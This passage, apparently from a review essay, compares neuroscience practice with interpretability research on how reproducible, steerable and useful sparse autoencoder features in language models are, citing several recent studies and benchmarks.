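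Longer training improves agreement but has not made it complete. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable components fell as training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off at about 8%.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Between 5 million and 50 million tokens, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's rule rose from 2% to 29% for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, and from 28% to 47% for a ReLU autoencoder. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with less data, so good reconstruction takes much less data than agreement on features. The study didn't compare independent runs at 500 million tokens, so it can't show how much they would agree. In two of the three pairs printed as examples, the matched latents have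 the same index number, which suggests that the runs shared their starting weights. If so, independent runs would probably agree less.

Features may be more stable across dictionary sizes than across seeds. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, under certain assumptions, SAEs of increasing size recover more and more of a fixed set of features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two text embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

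These results are compatible with a falling share of matches in larger dictionaries, because the number of reproducible features can grow while their share shrinks. Seventy per cent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, while 42% of 32,768 is about 13,800. The two studies used different models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

Part of the instability comes from the autoencoder's simple encoder, as Klindt and colleagues suspected. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with an optimisation that searches for the best sparse code for each input, then used these codes to update the dictionary. On artificial data with up to 12,288 known directions in 768 dimensions, this method recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where ordinary SAEs failed. Agreement between runs also correlated with recovery of the true directions,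 at 0.90 across methods and settings.

The gains on real models were smaller. Across two image models and two language models, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.84, 1.9% better than the strongest competing method. The correlation between matched codes was 0.78, 13.3% better.

Redundant latents can also raise agreement scores. When Choi and colleagues dropped the penalty that keeps latents distinct on one image model, agreement on directions rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were near-duplicates.

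### Changing activity in the brain

Experimenters can rarely change a population's activity along a single component, because a typical component has positive and negative weights on many neurons, while the usual tools excite or silence whole groups of cells. Lasers can now target individual neurons. In 2019, James Marshel and colleagues used them to stimulate small groups of cells in the visual cortex of mice that had learned to tell two orientations of stripes apart. Stimulating cells that preferred one orientation made the mice respond as if they had seen it. This shows that a group of similarly tuned neurons can drive behaviour, but it does not test a component with positive and negative weights across the population.

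A brain–computer interface avoids the difficulty because the experimenter decides how activity moves a cursor. In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues used one to test a subspace of activity in monkeys' motor cortex. The monkeys controlled a cursor with dozens of neurons, whose activity the interface first reduced to ten factors. In some sessions, the researchers rearranged how the factors moved the cursor, so the monkeys could succeed with patterns inside their usual subspace. In others, they rearranged how the neurons contributed to the factors, which required patterns outside it. Within a day, the monkeys learned to compensate much better when they could stay inside the subspace.

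The subspace therefore reflects a real constraint on the circuit, at least over a few hours. Emily Oby and colleagues later found that monkeys could produce new activity patterns after several days of training. But the earlier experiment doesn't single out any particular axes within the subspace, since the monkeys adapted to a rearrangement of the factors. One could test a demixed component's axis by rewarding a monkey for changing that component while holding the others still. If the brain controls the component separately, this should be easier to learn than controlling a rotated mixture in the same subspace.

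### Changing activity in a language model

In a language model, researchers can change a feature directly. To set latent i to a value α, they replace the activity x with

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ)bᵢ

where fᵢ is the latent's current value and bᵢ is its decoder column. Setting α to zero removes the feature, and a large α amplifies it. The formula changes x only along bᵢ, so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place.

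An effect in the predicted direction isn't enough, because a push can also change a variable it was meant to leave unchanged, as the two-neuron example showed. An experimenter who measured only responses to the stimulus would miss this and wrongly count the test as a success. The test also has to check behaviour that should stay the same and compare the result with simpler ways of producing the same change.

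Causal results may also be more reproducible than the features used to obtain them. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied small networks trained to solve equations from physics. SAEs trained from different seeds found different features, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 after matching. But a measure of the localisation of causal effects was stable across separately trained networks.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

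In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes trained on SAE codes outperform ordinary probing methods. For each of 113 classification tasks, they chose the best of several ordinary methods on validation data, then repeated the choice with SAE probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage when training data was limited to as few as two examples or when one class was rare. With mislabelled examples, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

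An SAE's code is computed from the original activity, so it can't contain more information than that activity. It could make the right information easier to find from few examples, and these tests were designed to detect that benefit.

SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in test sentences written in other languages. One of its eight latents responded to materials used in scientific experiments. Removing irrelevant latents improved this probe but made another worse.

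*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts at a time in two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The total was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Prompting steered best, followed by finetuning. For detection, one of the best methods subtracted the average activity without the concept from the average with it. SAEs did worse than this method on both tasks.

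The benchmark took its concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents, which a language model had written, so a wrong description counted against the SAE. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) instead labelled latents using Stack Exchange posts, which users tag with topics such as "baseball". It kept pairs of a latent and a tag in which the latent's activity predicted the tag and the latent strongly affected the model's output, and it chose a separate steering strength for each latent. The SAE then steered nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning, but still less well than prompting.

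This is a fair correction to the benchmark, but it shows only that some latents steer well, because the researchers kept the 50 best pairs after searching many latents and tags. The SAE may still have no good latent for a particular concept that someone wants to steer towards.

Better selection might narrow the gap. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that some random subsets of the top candidates steered better than the usual choice, the latents with the highest statistical scores.

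Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, linked the two tests by adding a penalty on large weights to SAEs for a small Pythia model. Among latents that survived training, the share common to three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The share of successful steering attempts rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But about 90% of the latents died, and 115 of the 300 survivors sampled for steering had no valid description, so the researchers didn't steer them. Counting those as failures would reduce 13.0% to 8.0%, removing most of the improvement.

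The evidence so far favours simple methods when the researcher already knows the concept. There are exceptions, such as earlier work cited by Kantamneni and colleagues in which removing SAE features was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions when labelled data were scarce. SAEs have a clearer advantage when the concept is unknown, as Peng and colleagues argued in their position paper.

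### Which practices transfer

Testing on held-out data transfers easily to language models but is less demanding there, because overfitting is a serious risk with a few hundred neurons and a handful of trials per condition, and a much smaller one with billions of tokens. Changing the kind of data is more informative, as in the living-room test and the sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues. In the sensitivity test, human raters judged 79% of the newly written texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, so most of the failures were due to the latent rather than the texts.

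Repeated fitting is the practice most worth copying. Users of tensor component analysis routinely run it from many starting points, whereas analyses of language models often rely on a single SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues also found a use for the extra runs. They pooled latents from several runs, started a new SAE from the most reproducible ones and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Reporting how often each latent reappears would take little extra work once the runs exist, and comparing subspaces as well would show when only the axes have changed.

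Replication across individuals is harder to do with language models. Retraining an SAE on the same model is like repeating an analysis of the same brain. The equivalent of scanning another person is training another language model from a different starting point, which takes a lot of compute for large models but is practical for small ones. *PhysSAE* used this design with small models. Training SAEs on different kinds of text is closer to showing the same person new stimuli.

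Artificial data with known features are easy to generate, but the results depend on how researchers generate them. In the crowded artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, most types of SAE recovered almost none of the true features, even when all were equally common. Choi and colleagues found generally high recovery with less crowding (3,072 equally common directions in 768 dimensions), but recovery fell sharply with larger dictionaries or rarer features. Nobody knows which setting resembles a real model. A good score on artificial data therefore shows only that a method can work, though failure on easy data is a strong reason to distrust it. In calcium imaging, researchers can check a cell with an electrode, but they have no equivalent check for a feature of a language model.

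Labelled experimental designs may transfer to language models better than anything else. When a rat rarely makes mistakes, some conditions have very few trials, but a researcher can write as many texts as needed for every combination of two variables. *AxBench* tested detectors on texts that included a related word used in a different sense, to catch those that respond to the word instead of the concept. Demixed PCA would work well on such data, but only for the variables the researcher chose to vary.

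Artificial networks are easier to study than brains in some ways. Researchers can observe every unit, so they avoid the errors that sparse component analysis produced when applied to only 20 of 124 units. They can also repeat an intervention on the same input as often as they like.

In a language model, the same input always produces the same activity, so there are no repeated trials in the usual sense. Researchers can average over differently worded texts, but the differences in wording are themselves part of what the network represents. In fMRI, by contrast, two scans of the same person show how much of a voxel's response is noise, and so how much a model could explain. The TopK autoencoder with 80 active latents left about 10% of the variance in GPT-2's activity unexplained, and none of that is measurement noise, so a complete account of the network would have to explain it.
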